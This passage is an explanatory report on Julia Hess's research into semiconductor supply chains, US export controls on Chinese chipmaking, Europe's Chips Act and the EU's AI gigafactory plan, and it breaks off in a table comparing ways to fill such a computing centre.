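# Julia Hess on chip supply chains, export controls and Europe's semiconductor policy

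## Who is Julia Hess, and how does she explain the chip shortages?

Julia Christina Hess is a policy researcher who works on semiconductors, the chips in computers, cars and many other machines. She leads the Global Chip Dynamics programme at interface, a Berlin technology-policy think tank called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) until 2024. Her publications cover chip supply, government rules on chip trade, Europe's industrial policy and, more recently, emissions from chip manufacturing. According to interface's *Julia Christina Hess*, she has presented her work to the European Parliament's Committee on Industry, Research and Energy and at New York Climate Week.

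Hess studied media culture and sociology in Cologne and then communication in Berlin. *Julia Hess*, from Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), lists earlier jobs in press and communications, the last of them at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. She joined SNV in 2019 as a student assistant on a project about international AI governance. By 2021 she was publishing on chips with Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a colleague who had already co-written SNV's introduction to the industry.

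interface's *Financial Transparency* lists the think tank's funders for 2024. Rhodium Consultancy and Open Forum Europe were among those that gave money specifically for the chip programme, and Rhodium gave much more than Open Forum Europe. The accounts are from three years after the main paper discussed in this section, so they do not show who paid for it.

### How a chip is made, and by whom

Engineers first design a chip's circuits, using specialised software and often ready-made blocks of circuitry that they license from other firms. In front-end manufacturing, a factory, or fab, then builds the circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds many chips. Back-end manufacturing, usually done at another site, involves assembling, testing and packaging the individual chips. The value chain is all these steps and everyone who supplies them.

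Integrated device manufacturers, such as Texas Instruments, design chips and make them in their own fabs. Other companies, such as Nvidia and AMD, only design chips and pay a foundry to make them. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. A company that relies on a foundry has to queue with the foundry's other customers for manufacturing capacity.

The central operation in a fab is lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on the wafer. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and is named in nanometres, with smaller numbers meaning denser circuits. Phones and AI computers need chips from the newest nodes, while cars, industrial machines and household appliances run largely on legacy chips,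 from nodes of roughly 20 to 180 nanometres.

### Several shortages at once

From late 2020, makers of cars, consoles and medical devices ran short of chips. In *Understanding the global chip shortages*, Kleinhans and Hess (2021) argued that several shortages were happening at once, at different production steps and in different supplier markets, and that none had a single cause. Politicians, by contrast, spoke of "the" chip shortage, and many concluded that the world needed more fabs.

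The shortages began when demand jumped and supply was disrupted. People bought laptops and consoles for life under lockdown, data centres bought servers, and some Chinese companies hoarded chips after the United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019. Chip sales in the second quarter of 2021 were 29% higher than a year before, though higher prices accounted for part of the rise. Meanwhile, fires at Japanese and Taiwanese plants, a drought in Taiwan, a winter storm in Texas, and lockdowns in Malaysia and Vietnam cut supply.

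Kleinhans and Hess identify six characteristics of the chip value chain that make accidents and surges in demand more damaging than in other industries. The first is capital intensity. A fab for 5-nanometre chips cost about $20 billion, and a large fab needs around 20 of ASML's most advanced machines at $175 million each, so one type of tool accounts for more than a sixth of the cost. The second is knowledge intensity. The industry spent over 14% of its revenue on research and development in 2020, and much of the skill in running a fab comes from decades of practice. Third, the work is divided among thousands of specialised companies, each supplying a chemical, a machine or a piece of software. Fourth, the chain is transnational, because no region has every input or can perform every step. Fifth, lock-in is strong, because engineers design a chip for one company's process node and cannot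 simply take it to another foundry. Sixth, manufacturing is slow, with a wafer spending 12 weeks in the fab on average and up to 20.

Because production is slow, a power cut can ruin up to 12 weeks of work in progress. The other characteristics cause damage in combination.

| Weakness | Characteristics that produce it | Effect in 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| High entry barriers | Capital and knowledge intensity | No outsider could step in when demand outran supply |
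| Full fabs | Capital intensity | Little free capacity, and owners wary of adding more |
| Few suppliers | Knowledge intensity, division of labour, lock-in | Buyers had no second source to turn to |
| Geographic concentration | Division of labour across countries | One local disaster hit many companies together |

Kleinhans and Hess illustrate the entry barriers by comparing chips with hand sanitiser. Distilleries began making sanitiser within weeks in 2020, but no newcomer could start making chips that quickly. Supply was also concentrated. South Korea and Taiwan held 75% of the world's foundry capacity, and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron had 90% of the market for one type of fab machine.

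### The arithmetic of a full fab

A fab's machines cost the same whether they run or stand idle, so owners need to use at least 80% of capacity to make a profit, and they aim to use more. In the third quarter of 2020, as the shortages began, average utilisation was already 95%, which left room to increase output by about 5%.

Making more chips takes months or years. Suppose a customer asked for more chips on 1 October 2020. If the fab had a free slot, the finished chips would arrive four to six months later, between February and April 2021. If the owner had to install more machines in an existing fab, that would take at least a year according to one passage of the paper and 18 months according to another, and the first extra wafers would then need 12 weeks of processing. A new fab would take about three years to build and ramp up production, until late 2023.

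The 5% limit is not a hard ceiling, since TSMC's chief executive said in spring 2021 that the company's fabs had been running at over 100% of capacity for a year. Kleinhans and Hess also cite a market forecast that 21% more chips would be sold in 2021 than in 2020, which 5% of spare capacity could not supply. They do not reconcile the two figures, but new machines, older stocks and a slower start to 2020 presumably made up the difference. The 5% figure works best as a limit on how much the industry can raise output within a few months, which was all the time the carmakers had.

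### How the carmakers ran out

In the first half of 2020, carmakers expected a slump and cancelled chip orders. Consumer electronics companies took over the freed capacity almost at once. Demand for cars then recovered sooner than carmakers had forecast. They kept hardly any stock, because stock counts as waste in just-in-time production. When their suppliers returned to the foundries and integrated device manufacturers in the fourth quarter, almost every production slot was taken.

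Carmakers also had little influence as customers, because automotive chips made up less than 12% of the chip market, well behind phones and computers. They couldn't shop around either, because safety rules require certification of the production process as well as the chip, and few fabs have it. By the end of 2020, the waiting time for automotive microcontrollers, the small processors that run functions such as airbags and windows, had reached 14 weeks and was still rising. Forecasters estimated the loss for 2021 at 6.3 to 7.1 million vehicles. Toyota kept its lines running longer than most competitors, apparently because it held stocks of critical chips and had closer ties to its suppliers.

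There was also a lesser-known shortage of Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF) substrates, the layers that connect the parts inside a packaged chip. Graphics cards, servers and laptops depend on them. Margins on substrates are low, so for years their makers had added little capacity. As demand rose, the Taiwanese supplier Unimicron had two fires within a few months, and three suppliers had yields so low that they discarded more than 30% of what they made. Some customers switched to a smaller firm, Nan Ya, which had 6% of the market and could not replace Unimicron. In March 2021, supply was forecast to fall short by at least 25%. New fabs would not have helped, because the chips they made would still have needed substrates.

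The two cases support the claim that the shortage had several parts. They support the claim about causes less fully, because the same jump in demand lies behind both, and the carmakers' decision to cancel orders did much of the damage in their case. The paper describes how each factor worked but doesn't measure how much each contributed. Its evidence comes mostly from the trade press, consultancies, company earnings calls and industry associations.

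### Who pays for spare capacity?

Kleinhans and Hess conclude that subsidies for fabs and more transparency about supply chains would, by themselves, do very little for resilience. A fab built with public money has the same running economics as any other, so its owner will run it at full capacity. Protection against the next surge in demand requires fabs with spare capacity, which someone has to pay for. "Who pays for that if not their customers?" they ask, though customers had until then seen no reason to.

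They put no price on the spare capacity, but a rough estimate is possible. A fab at 80% utilisation could raise its output by a quarter at short notice, against 5% for a fab at 95%. But it would spread the cost of its building and machines over 80 wafers instead of 95, which raises that cost by about 19% per wafer. An owner who kept this much capacity spare while others did not would lose orders to a fuller and cheaper rival.

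Supporters of subsidies mostly base their case on where the industry is located. *The Missing Strategy in Europe's Chip Ambitions* (Kleinhans, 2024) describes how the American industry association and Boston Consulting Group argued for US support in 2020 by pointing to a steep decline in American and European shares of chip production. Kleinhans considers their data selective and skewed, but he does not dispute the same report's $20 billion figure for a new fab, which the 2021 paper uses. The European Commission argued in 2021 that dependence on Asian fabs and American design tools left Europe exposed to trade disputes, and the EU Chips Act followed.

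This argument has some force even if every subsidised fab runs at full capacity, because a fab in Texas or Saxony still produces when an earthquake stops one in Taiwan. Kleinhans and Hess accept this when they write that governments can reduce geographic concentration in the long term. That is in some tension with their statement, on the same page, that merely subsidising fabs will do very little against external shocks.

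The paper also leaves out an economic argument for public money. When a cheap chip is missing, the losses spread to car workers, dealers and hospitals, none of whom has a contract with the fab. Chip buyers and sellers who consider only their own losses will pay for too little reserve capacity or stock, which is a reason for governments to fund more of either. The argument gives much weaker support to a grant for a fab whose owner has not promised to keep capacity free, so the paper's conclusion holds on this point. For carmakers, stock is probably the cheaper insurance, since a microcontroller costs very little compared with the car that needs it.

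### The memory shortage as a test

A new shortage began in late 2025, this time in memory chips. The two main kinds are DRAM, a computer's working memory, and NAND, which keeps data when the power is off. AI data centres buy enormous quantities of both. They also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of DRAM that sit beside the AI processor. The large makers are Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

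Supply has responded slowly to demand and prices have risen sharply, much as the 2021 analysis would predict. The market research firm Counterpoint, cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, put DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 369% above the year before, with shipments up only about 4%. Micron's managers expected industry shipments to grow faster, by a percentage in the low to mid 20s for 2026 as a whole. Either shipment figure implies that the average price more than tripled.

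The causes look simpler than in 2021. Demand from AI outweighs everything else, and there has been no string of fires and lockdowns, so the description of many shortages with many causes fits less well. But the bottlenecks are familiar. In *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026), the transcript of a call with investors, Micron's managers blame long construction times, a lack of skilled building workers, permits and energy supply. They also say that high-bandwidth memory takes production away from ordinary memory. Makers of phones and laptops now wait behind customers who can pay more, as carmakers did in 2020. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*, the client business was Micron's only unit to ship less memory that quarter.

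Customers are now paying in advance. Kleinhans and Hess saw this beginning in 2021, when some foundries were negotiating long-term agreements and prepayments. By June 2026 Micron had signed 16 "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the customer pays for an agreed volume whether or not it wants the chips. These contracts typically run for three years with automotive customers and five years with others. Lichtenberg (2026), in *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff*, counts nine smaller automotive suppliers among the signatories, which suggests that part of the car industry has learned from 2020. By October Micron had signed 26 of these contracts, with $32 billion in financial commitments from customers, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Samsung is moving 60 to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements, according to Chen's *Samsung* (2026).

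So customers will pay after all, but so far they are reserving supply in advance rather than paying for spare capacity. The cash deposits work more like loans, since Micron will return them in the later part of the term. Companies without such a contract have less memory to compete for than before. The agreements may still help with another of the weaknesses from 2021, the reluctance to build. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors that the agreements gave the company more confidence to invest, though he also promised to stay "disciplined" and to adjust supply plans to the market.

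Public money came too late to affect this shortage. Micron received a payment from the US CHIPS programme, which subsidises chip factories, in the quarter that ended in August 2025, after reaching a construction milestone at its first new fab in Idaho, its managers reported in Micron's *MU Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The fab should produce its first wafers in mid-2027, well over a year after the shortage began. In the nine months to May 2026, the company received $3.0 billion in government incentives, equal to about 15% of the $19.6 billion it spent on plant and equipment (Micron, 2026). Its gross margin of 87% in the following quarter already gives it a strong reason to build, and faster permits might now help its customers more than larger grants. This doesn't prove that subsidies are useless, because the Idaho fab will add supply when it opens, and nobody can observe how long the shortage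 would have lasted without it.

Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, reported that both Korean makers expect the shortage to last for years despite rising investment. But memory makers have long tended to build too much in good years, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the risk of overcapacity once the new fabs open. In a glut, the take-or-pay contracts would require customers to pay Micron for chips they no longer needed, at prices with a guaranteed floor, so customers would in effect cover part of the cost of unneeded capacity. That would be closer to what Kleinhans and Hess were asking for, although the customers signed to escape a shortage.

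## How far do export controls hold back China's chip industry?

Export controls are rules that forbid certain exports or require a government licence for them. On 7 October 2022 the United States introduced a broad set of them to slow China's progress in advanced chips. Five months later, in *Running on Ice*, Hess and three colleagues argued that these controls strongly held back China's most advanced chipmaking but left the country free to expand in legacy chips (Kleinhans, Goujon and colleagues, 2023). Two of those colleagues, Reva Goujon and Lauren Dudley, wrote for Rhodium Group, a research firm that published the note through its advisory service for companies dealing with China.

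### What the October 2022 controls restricted

The heaviest restrictions fell on chips for high-performance computing, such as Nvidia's H100, which is used to train and run AI models. If such a chip depends on American technology, the US government can block its sale to any Chinese customer and stop a foreign foundry from making it to a Chinese design. Other rules restricted the software and machines that Chinese fabs need to make processors at 14 nanometres or below. The controls also covered tools for making advanced memory, including NAND chips with 128 or more layers.

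YMTC, a Chinese NAND maker, had almost 5% of the world market by some estimates when the memory rules took effect. Kleinhans and colleagues wrote that Washington had forced it out of the competitive market, and that a $7 billion rescue from state-backed funds did little to replace its American tools. Their conclusion was premature, since later in 2023 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found a 232-layer YMTC chip in a consumer drive.

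The rule scored computing chips by multiplying their operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers they process, and set the threshold at 4,800. Multiplying by bit length makes chips comparable, because a processor can handle short numbers faster than long ones. Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers, and scores 4,992 either way.

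| Chip | Use | Trillions of operations per second × bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNISOC T820 | Phones | 8 × 8 | 64 |
| Horizon Robotics Journey 5 | Self-driving functions in cars | 128 × 8 | 1,024 |
| Nvidia A100 | AI data centres | 624 × 8 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia H200 | AI data centres | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 |

The two Chinese chips that Kleinhans and colleagues used as examples were far below the threshold, so their designers could continue to compete abroad, although Washington could change the threshold at any time.

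The 2022 rule applied only to chips that met a performance threshold and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, so Nvidia sold China a version of the A100 with a slower connection. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped the connection test and added a measure of density, which is a chip's performance score divided by its area in square millimetres. Under the main test, a chip now needs a licence if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92. The density condition makes it harder to replace one large processor with several small ones. The T820 and the Journey 5 still score too low for either condition.

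But a low score no longer always exempts a chip. In January 2025 the department issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires a foundry to presume that a chip from an advanced node is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer or packaging company assures it otherwise. This affects companies like UNISOC, which relies on TSMC's 6-nanometre process for the T820. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists the rule among several late additions.

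US policy has loosened for some of the most powerful chips. Washington considers H200 sales to China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), although the H200 scores more than three times the original threshold. Nvidia has nevertheless stopped selling licensed H200s in China.

### Why Washington needed the Dutch and the Japanese

The United States could not cut China off from chipmaking machines on its own. ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan make the advanced lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron is a leading supplier of other equipment. If these companies had kept selling freely and developed substitutes for the American machines, Chinese fabs could have replaced much of what they lost. An analysis on JD Supra, a legal news service, suggested that the American measures might set China back by a decade with Dutch and Japanese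 cooperation, but by only a couple of years without it. It gives no calculation for either figure.

Washington imposed its export controls first and negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands afterwards, which CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* describes as a major diplomatic gamble. Both governments agreed to join in late January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did so for ASML's more advanced DUV machines in September. A year later the Dutch government added two older DUV models. It had never allowed ASML to ship EUV machines to China.

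The EU has a smaller role. It keeps a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses, but national authorities decide on the export licences. In 2025 the European Commission added some chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips to the list. The Dutch government still decides whether ASML can export a machine.

### Advanced chips since 2022

In August 2023 Huawei released a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre-class processor made by SMIC, China's largest foundry. Five months earlier, Kleinhans and colleagues had written that Chinese phone makers could not escape their heavy dependence on foreign foundries for leading-edge chips, but Huawei had now partly done so. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it used DUV machines and exposed some layers several times to print finer patterns, which takes longer and ruins more chips. SMIC had already used this method before the controls,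 since TechInsights had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022. The phone showed that SMIC could make such chips in commercial quantities.

It did not show that SMIC had caught up, since Apple released a phone with a 3-nanometre TSMC processor a few weeks later. The note also used "freeze" for the aim of the American policy, but "brake" was a better word, because the controls had left a route to 7 nanometres open while making each further step slow and expensive.

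AI chips are a harder test because data centres need them in enormous numbers. Huawei's Ascend series is China's main alternative to Nvidia. In December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). But the research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The obstacle is the chips rather than electricity. Huawei produces far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

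One would expect limited output and lower efficiency from a foundry without EUV machines, so the gap supports the claim that the controls slow China's chip industry. But it can't be used to measure their effect, because Epoch AI compared two sites rather than two countries, and China was already behind in 2022.

China's chip research has advanced much faster than its manufacturing. interface's *Who is developing the chips of the future?* (2021), which Hess wrote with Kleinhans, Pegah Maham and Anna Semenova, measured each country's share of papers at three leading chip conferences between 1995 and 2020. China's share rose from 4% in 2015 to 10% in 2020, when it overtook Japan's. American institutions contributed to more than 40% of papers on average over the whole period. The national shares add up to more than 100% because a paper counted once for each country where its authors' institutions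 were based. eeNews Europe noted that the count covered only the main technical programmes, leaving out keynotes and invited papers.

*Who is developing the chips of the future?* (Kleinhans, Hess and Hemmen, 2023) updated the study. The rise has since continued at one of the conferences, the International Solid-State Circuits Conference. *China submits 96 papers to top chip design conference* (Chuang and Hsiao) reported that China's total for the 2026 meeting was nearly double that of the United States or South Korea. Conference papers don't show that a country can manufacture what its researchers design, but they suggest that a lack of research talent isn't holding Chinese chipmakers back, and that many capable people will work on any gap in machinery the controls create.

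### The expansion in legacy chips

Many useful chips gain little from smaller circuits. Power semiconductors, analog chips and most microcontrollers can use older nodes that Chinese foundries have already mastered, and the 2022 controls on logic chips did not cover those nodes. Kleinhans and colleagues used a database from the industry association SEMI to estimate where companies would make such chips. At 50 to 180 nanometres, fabs announced by March 2023 would add about 900,000 wafers a month in China over three to five years, compared with 1.1 million in the rest of the world.

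China would build 45% of the new capacity, but its share of total capacity would rise only from 30% to 33%. The 33% is calculated from the note's chart, which shows 3.54 million wafers a month for China and 7.16 million for the rest of the world once the planned fabs are included. The note's text gives a slightly higher share, 35%. The change is larger for foundries alone, where Kleinhans and colleagues thought China could reach 46% of capacity within a decade.

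One of these shifts looks further along in the note's summary than in the body. According to the summary, China and Taiwan have 80% of foundry capacity at 20 to 45 nanometres. In the body, 80% is a projection for three to five years ahead. The body also gives the two around 60% of manufacturing capacity in March 2023, but that figure is not comparable because it includes the fabs of integrated device manufacturers. Even with the planned fabs, the chart gives China and Taiwan only 61% of all capacity. Most of the gap between 60% and 80% must therefore come from leaving out integrated device manufacturers, and the foundry share may already have been near 80% in 2023. The summary's 70% for 50 to 180 nanometres also looks like a projection presented as a fact, because it equals the 46% projected for China plus the 24% projected for Taiwan.

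SEMI also lists each fab under its most advanced node, so a fab that makes 20-, 45- and 90-nanometre chips may count only as a 20-nanometre fab. This makes the split between the two groups of nodes uncertain.

Including planned fabs, the EU has about 17% of capacity at 50 to 180 nanometres, more than Taiwan or the United States. But it has less than 6% at 20 to 45 nanometres, a range that matters for microcontrollers.

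It is too early to judge the projections. The Federal Reserve (2025) put China's share of legacy capacity at about 30%, but its data end in 2023 and also draw on SEMI, so they are not an independent check. Construction has continued, and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that he expected new Chinese fabs to support demand for equipment in 2027 and beyond (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). A related forecast by Kleinhans and colleagues, that China's growth in legacy chips would provoke American measures against buying them, has already come true. In January 2025 the United States doubled its tariff on Chinese chips to 50%.

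It is less clear whether export controls caused the expansion. The note describes legacy chips as the easiest option for Chinese companies under pressure. But new fabs take so long to build that many of those in the March 2023 data must have been in preparation before October 2022. China had also committed around $150 billion to its chip industry for 2014 to 2030, so the controls probably strengthened an existing plan.

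### How a European supplier can lose ground

Microcontrollers show how Chinese companies could turn capacity into sales. In 2021 five suppliers held 82% of this $20 billion market. Three of them, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Infineon, were European. Engineers who know one supplier's software are reluctant to learn another's, which normally protects the leaders.

The Chinese company GigaDevice got around this by making microcontrollers compatible with STMicroelectronics' STM32 series, so customers could often swap one for the other. During the shortages of 2020 and 2021, customers had to wait 52 weeks or more for most STM32 chips. GigaDevice offered its compatible chips, and its microcontroller revenue rose from $122 million to $363 million in a year.

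That was still less than 2% of the market, and STMicroelectronics' microcontroller sales grew by 35% in the same year. GigaDevice seems to have taken orders that STMicroelectronics could not fill. STMicroelectronics could lose customers later if those who tested the substitute in an emergency keep it because it is cheaper.

The car chip market is harder to enter because suppliers need safety certification and have to guarantee supply for years. In 2023, Chinese chips in international markets mostly ran simple functions such as seat controls and lighting. But Chinese brands held more than 80% of China's electric car market, and they had good reason to buy Chinese chips, which the US government could not block. European chipmakers could therefore lose sales in China well before German cars use Chinese microcontrollers to control their brakes.

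### Nexperia

In autumn 2025 carmakers ran short of some of the simplest chips they use. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes basic components found throughout a car's electronics. At the end of September, Washington extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies, including Wingtech, to their subsidiaries. A day later, the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, citing serious problems with its management. Beijing responded in October by restricting exports of Nexperia's Chinese-made chips, which disrupted car production around the world (Reuters, *China Warns Auto Industry of Chip Shortages on Renewed Nexperia Dispute*, 2026).

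The episode supports the warning about dependence on China, but the note measured wafer capacity, and the dependence was in back-end manufacturing. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe and sends most of them to China for that step, so those chips would count as European in a measure of wafer capacity. More European fabs would not have helped, just as they would not have relieved the earlier shortage of substrates.

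The dispute continued into spring 2026. CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026) reports that in February a Dutch court upheld its interim measures and ordered an investigation into Nexperia, although carmakers had by then found ways around the shortage. Roos's *Nexperia NL denies frustrating Chinese production* (2026) reports that in March the Dutch headquarters rejected a Chinese claim that it was holding up production by cutting off access to IT systems.

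Hess appears to have commented very little on these events. None of the titles that interface lists under her name deals with Nexperia or with Dutch and Japanese controls.

### Should the controls be tighter?

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill before the US Congress, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill would cover more DUV machines and require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines already in China. It is not yet law, but on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

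Supporters want to close the gaps between American and allied rules. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, complained to Congress in 2025 that other countries were "backfilling", or selling what American companies could not (van Gerven, 2025, *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*). SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips on the kind of machine the bill would restrict, which supports their case. Servicing matters too, because lithography machines need regular maintenance and parts. If a shortage of good machines limits Huawei's output, tighter rules would address that constraint.

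ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, objects that a ban would push Chinese companies to develop competing machines faster. ASML has an interest in arguing this, with up to $9 billion of sales at risk according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Beijing was already funding self-sufficiency long before the controls. Still, Chinese fabs have little reason to try an unproven local machine while they can buy a better one from ASML, and a ban would give local toolmakers those customers. How much this matters depends on how long the toolmakers would need to catch up, which neither side can know.

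The Dutch government objects to the method. The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online reports in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise". The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also voiced serious concerns. Sovereignty is one reason for the objections. Another is that a public American deadline would make it harder for the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their rules discreetly, which they have often done to limit Chinese retaliation, as CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* points out.

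The Nexperia dispute showed how retaliation can hurt European carmakers. This risk seems a stronger objection to tighter controls than ASML's, because the benefit of the controls would come slowly and mainly in advanced chips, while China could interrupt the supply of simple ones within days. Europe could weaken this objection by building up stocks and back-end capacity outside China before the next dispute.

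## What should European governments do about chips and AI computing?

The EU adopted its Chips Act in 2023, in response to the chip shortages. The Act has three pillars. The first funds research, including pilot lines on which companies can try out new manufacturing processes. The second allows member states to subsidise fabs of a kind that Europe lacks. Under the third, the Commission and the member states watch for coming shortages, and in a declared crisis the Commission can demand information from companies and order subsidised fabs to make urgently needed chips first.

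The EU also aims to raise its share of world chip production from about 10% to 20% by 2030, but it is very unlikely to get there. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors pointed out that the Commission's own forecast was 11.7%.

### Who should watch the supply chain?

Hess and Kleinhans object to the monitoring part of the Act and want governments to map the value chain but leave monitoring to industry. Mapping is long-term research into which companies perform each step, where they are, and who could replace them. Monitoring means following orders, stocks and waiting times closely enough to warn of the next shortage. The final Act gives the Commission both tasks.

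Companies have better data for monitoring than governments do. They see their own orders every day and treat them as trade secrets, so an official would get the figures late or not at all. But industry has a poor record too, as carmakers showed when they cancelled chip orders in 2020. A government that could see many companies' orders together might also notice customers placing the same order with several suppliers.

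The argument for mapping supply chains is stronger. A good map would have shown years in advance that Nexperia depended on Chinese packaging, but no warning system based on orders would have predicted the dispute between the Dutch and Chinese governments.

Kleinhans and Lee (2021), in *China's rise in semiconductors and Europe*, had already asked for continuous mapping, along with investment in chip design and back-end manufacturing. They thanked Hess, who was not an author of the brief, for her help.

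In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a replacement for the Chips Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve. The Commission's *Proposal for the Chips Act 2.0* (2026) justifies the new law by Europe's continuing dependence on other countries for chip design and advanced manufacturing. The Commission still wants to monitor the supply chain. Digital Watch's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 to strengthen semiconductor ecosystem* lists stronger "supply chain intelligence" among the proposal's aims.

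Industry groups defend both laws. AENEAS's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) says the first Act helped mobilise more than €52 billion in public and private investment and improved coordination in crises. AENEAS represents companies and institutes in electronics research, many of which benefit from such programmes. Its figure does not show how much companies would have invested without the Act. SEMI (2026), whose members include suppliers of fab equipment, called the new proposal "a major step forward".

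### What governments promise each other

Europe cannot host the whole chip value chain, so it also needs partnerships with the countries that host the rest. For *Chip Diplomacy*, Hess and Kleinhans (2023) examined more than 150 public documents from such partnerships, including joint statements, speeches and memorandums. They asked how broad each partnership's objectives were, how the partners meant to achieve them, and whether different partnerships had the same priorities.

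They found that the United States mainly seeks production outside China. Packaging is labour-intensive and earns low margins, so companies are unlikely to bring it back to America, and Washington encourages it in countries such as India and Vietnam instead. The European Commission's agreements with Japan, South Korea and Singapore focus on joint research and early warning of shortages. South Korea has a working group with the United States on export controls, which had hit Samsung and SK Hynix hard, but it agreed with the EU only to "exchange views" on them.

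Few of the partnerships address skilled labour, although Hess and Kleinhans cite a forecast that the industry will need a million more workers by 2030 than it had in 2021. One exception is the EU-Japan agreement, which at least includes plans for skills workshops.

Hess and Kleinhans acknowledge the limits of relying on public documents. Governments keep sensitive talks secret and word their announcements vaguely, and even a clear plan depends on officials to carry it out and companies to cooperate. Secrecy is probably the most serious problem. The talks that led to Dutch and Japanese export controls were among the most important chip diplomacy of 2023, but the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, refused to say anything about them. The study therefore shows what governments were willing to promise in public, which may differ from what they wanted most.

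The Commission's agreements left a gap in European policy because they contained very little about moving packaging to friendlier countries, which would have helped in the Nexperia dispute. In a 2025 radio programme, *Europas Traum von der digitalen Souveränität*, Hess (2025) supported partnerships but also called for strengthening the fields in which Europe already has a key role, such as lithography.

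### The gigafactory plan and its missing customers

In April 2025 the Commission announced a plan for five AI gigafactories, publicly supported computing centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. They would train and run frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models. The Commission proposed a €20 billion fund to cover about a third of the capital cost. The EU was already setting up smaller centres, called AI factories, with up to 25,000 chips each. Officials count the chips in "H100 equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, to compare centres with different hardware.

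Hess and Sieker (2025), in *Built for Purpose?*, argue that the plan treats a lack of computing power as Europe's main problem and neglects demand. Felix Sieker works at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that published the brief jointly with interface. Leaving AI chips idle is extremely expensive, so a company that builds an AI computing centre usually signs up a large customer or rents capacity to many smaller ones. Hess and Sieker asked which customers a European gigafactory could expect.

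They began by counting the AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first to pass that threshold, in 2023. They took a list of 33 models from Epoch AI and added three newer ones, one of them on evidence they call inconclusive. Of these 36 models, 28 were American, 6 Asian and 2 European, both from the French company Mistral. Five American labs had trained 25 of the models. The brief's text describes all six Asian models as Chinese but names only five. The sixth in its chart is from Aramco, the Saudi oil company.

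The count is only a rough guide to demand because it excludes the computing needed to run models once people use them. It may also overstate Europe's demand for training. An H100 can sustain roughly 400 trillion calculations a second in training, so a gigafactory with 100,000 of them would reach the threshold in about three days and could train two models of that size in less than a week. Newer models take much longer, since the computing needed to train the leading ones has grown more than fourfold a year. Even so, Europe would need many more labs like Mistral to keep five such centres busy with training.

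Hess and Sieker warn against reading the low Chinese number as a lack of ability. Many Chinese labs do not disclose how much computing they use, and American export controls limit their access to advanced chips. They still produce very capable models, which Hess and Sieker attribute to more efficient training methods and a large pool of researchers. The labs' success supports the argument that Europe needs more than chips. Hess and Sieker also list a shortage of talent and limited access to training data among Europe's weaknesses, and a gigafactory would fix neither. But the Chinese example doesn't show that computing power is unimportant, since the same labs might do better with more of it.

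### One big customer or many small ones

Hess and Sieker then mapped existing and planned computing centres in the United States and Europe with more than 30,000 AI chips each. Many had only been announced, and the capacity of many was unknown. Some AI companies, such as xAI, build their own centres. For the rest, the map suggests two ways to fill a gigafactory.

| | Anchor customer | Many clients |
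|---|---|---|
| Users | One or a few frontier AI labs | Companies, start-ups and universities |
| Work | Training and running the largest models | Smaller and more varied jobs |
| Example | OpenAI at Oracle's centre in Abilene, Texas | Nebius's centre in Mäntsälä, Finland |
| Difficulty in Europe | Mistral is the only leading lab | Private providers are often cheaper |

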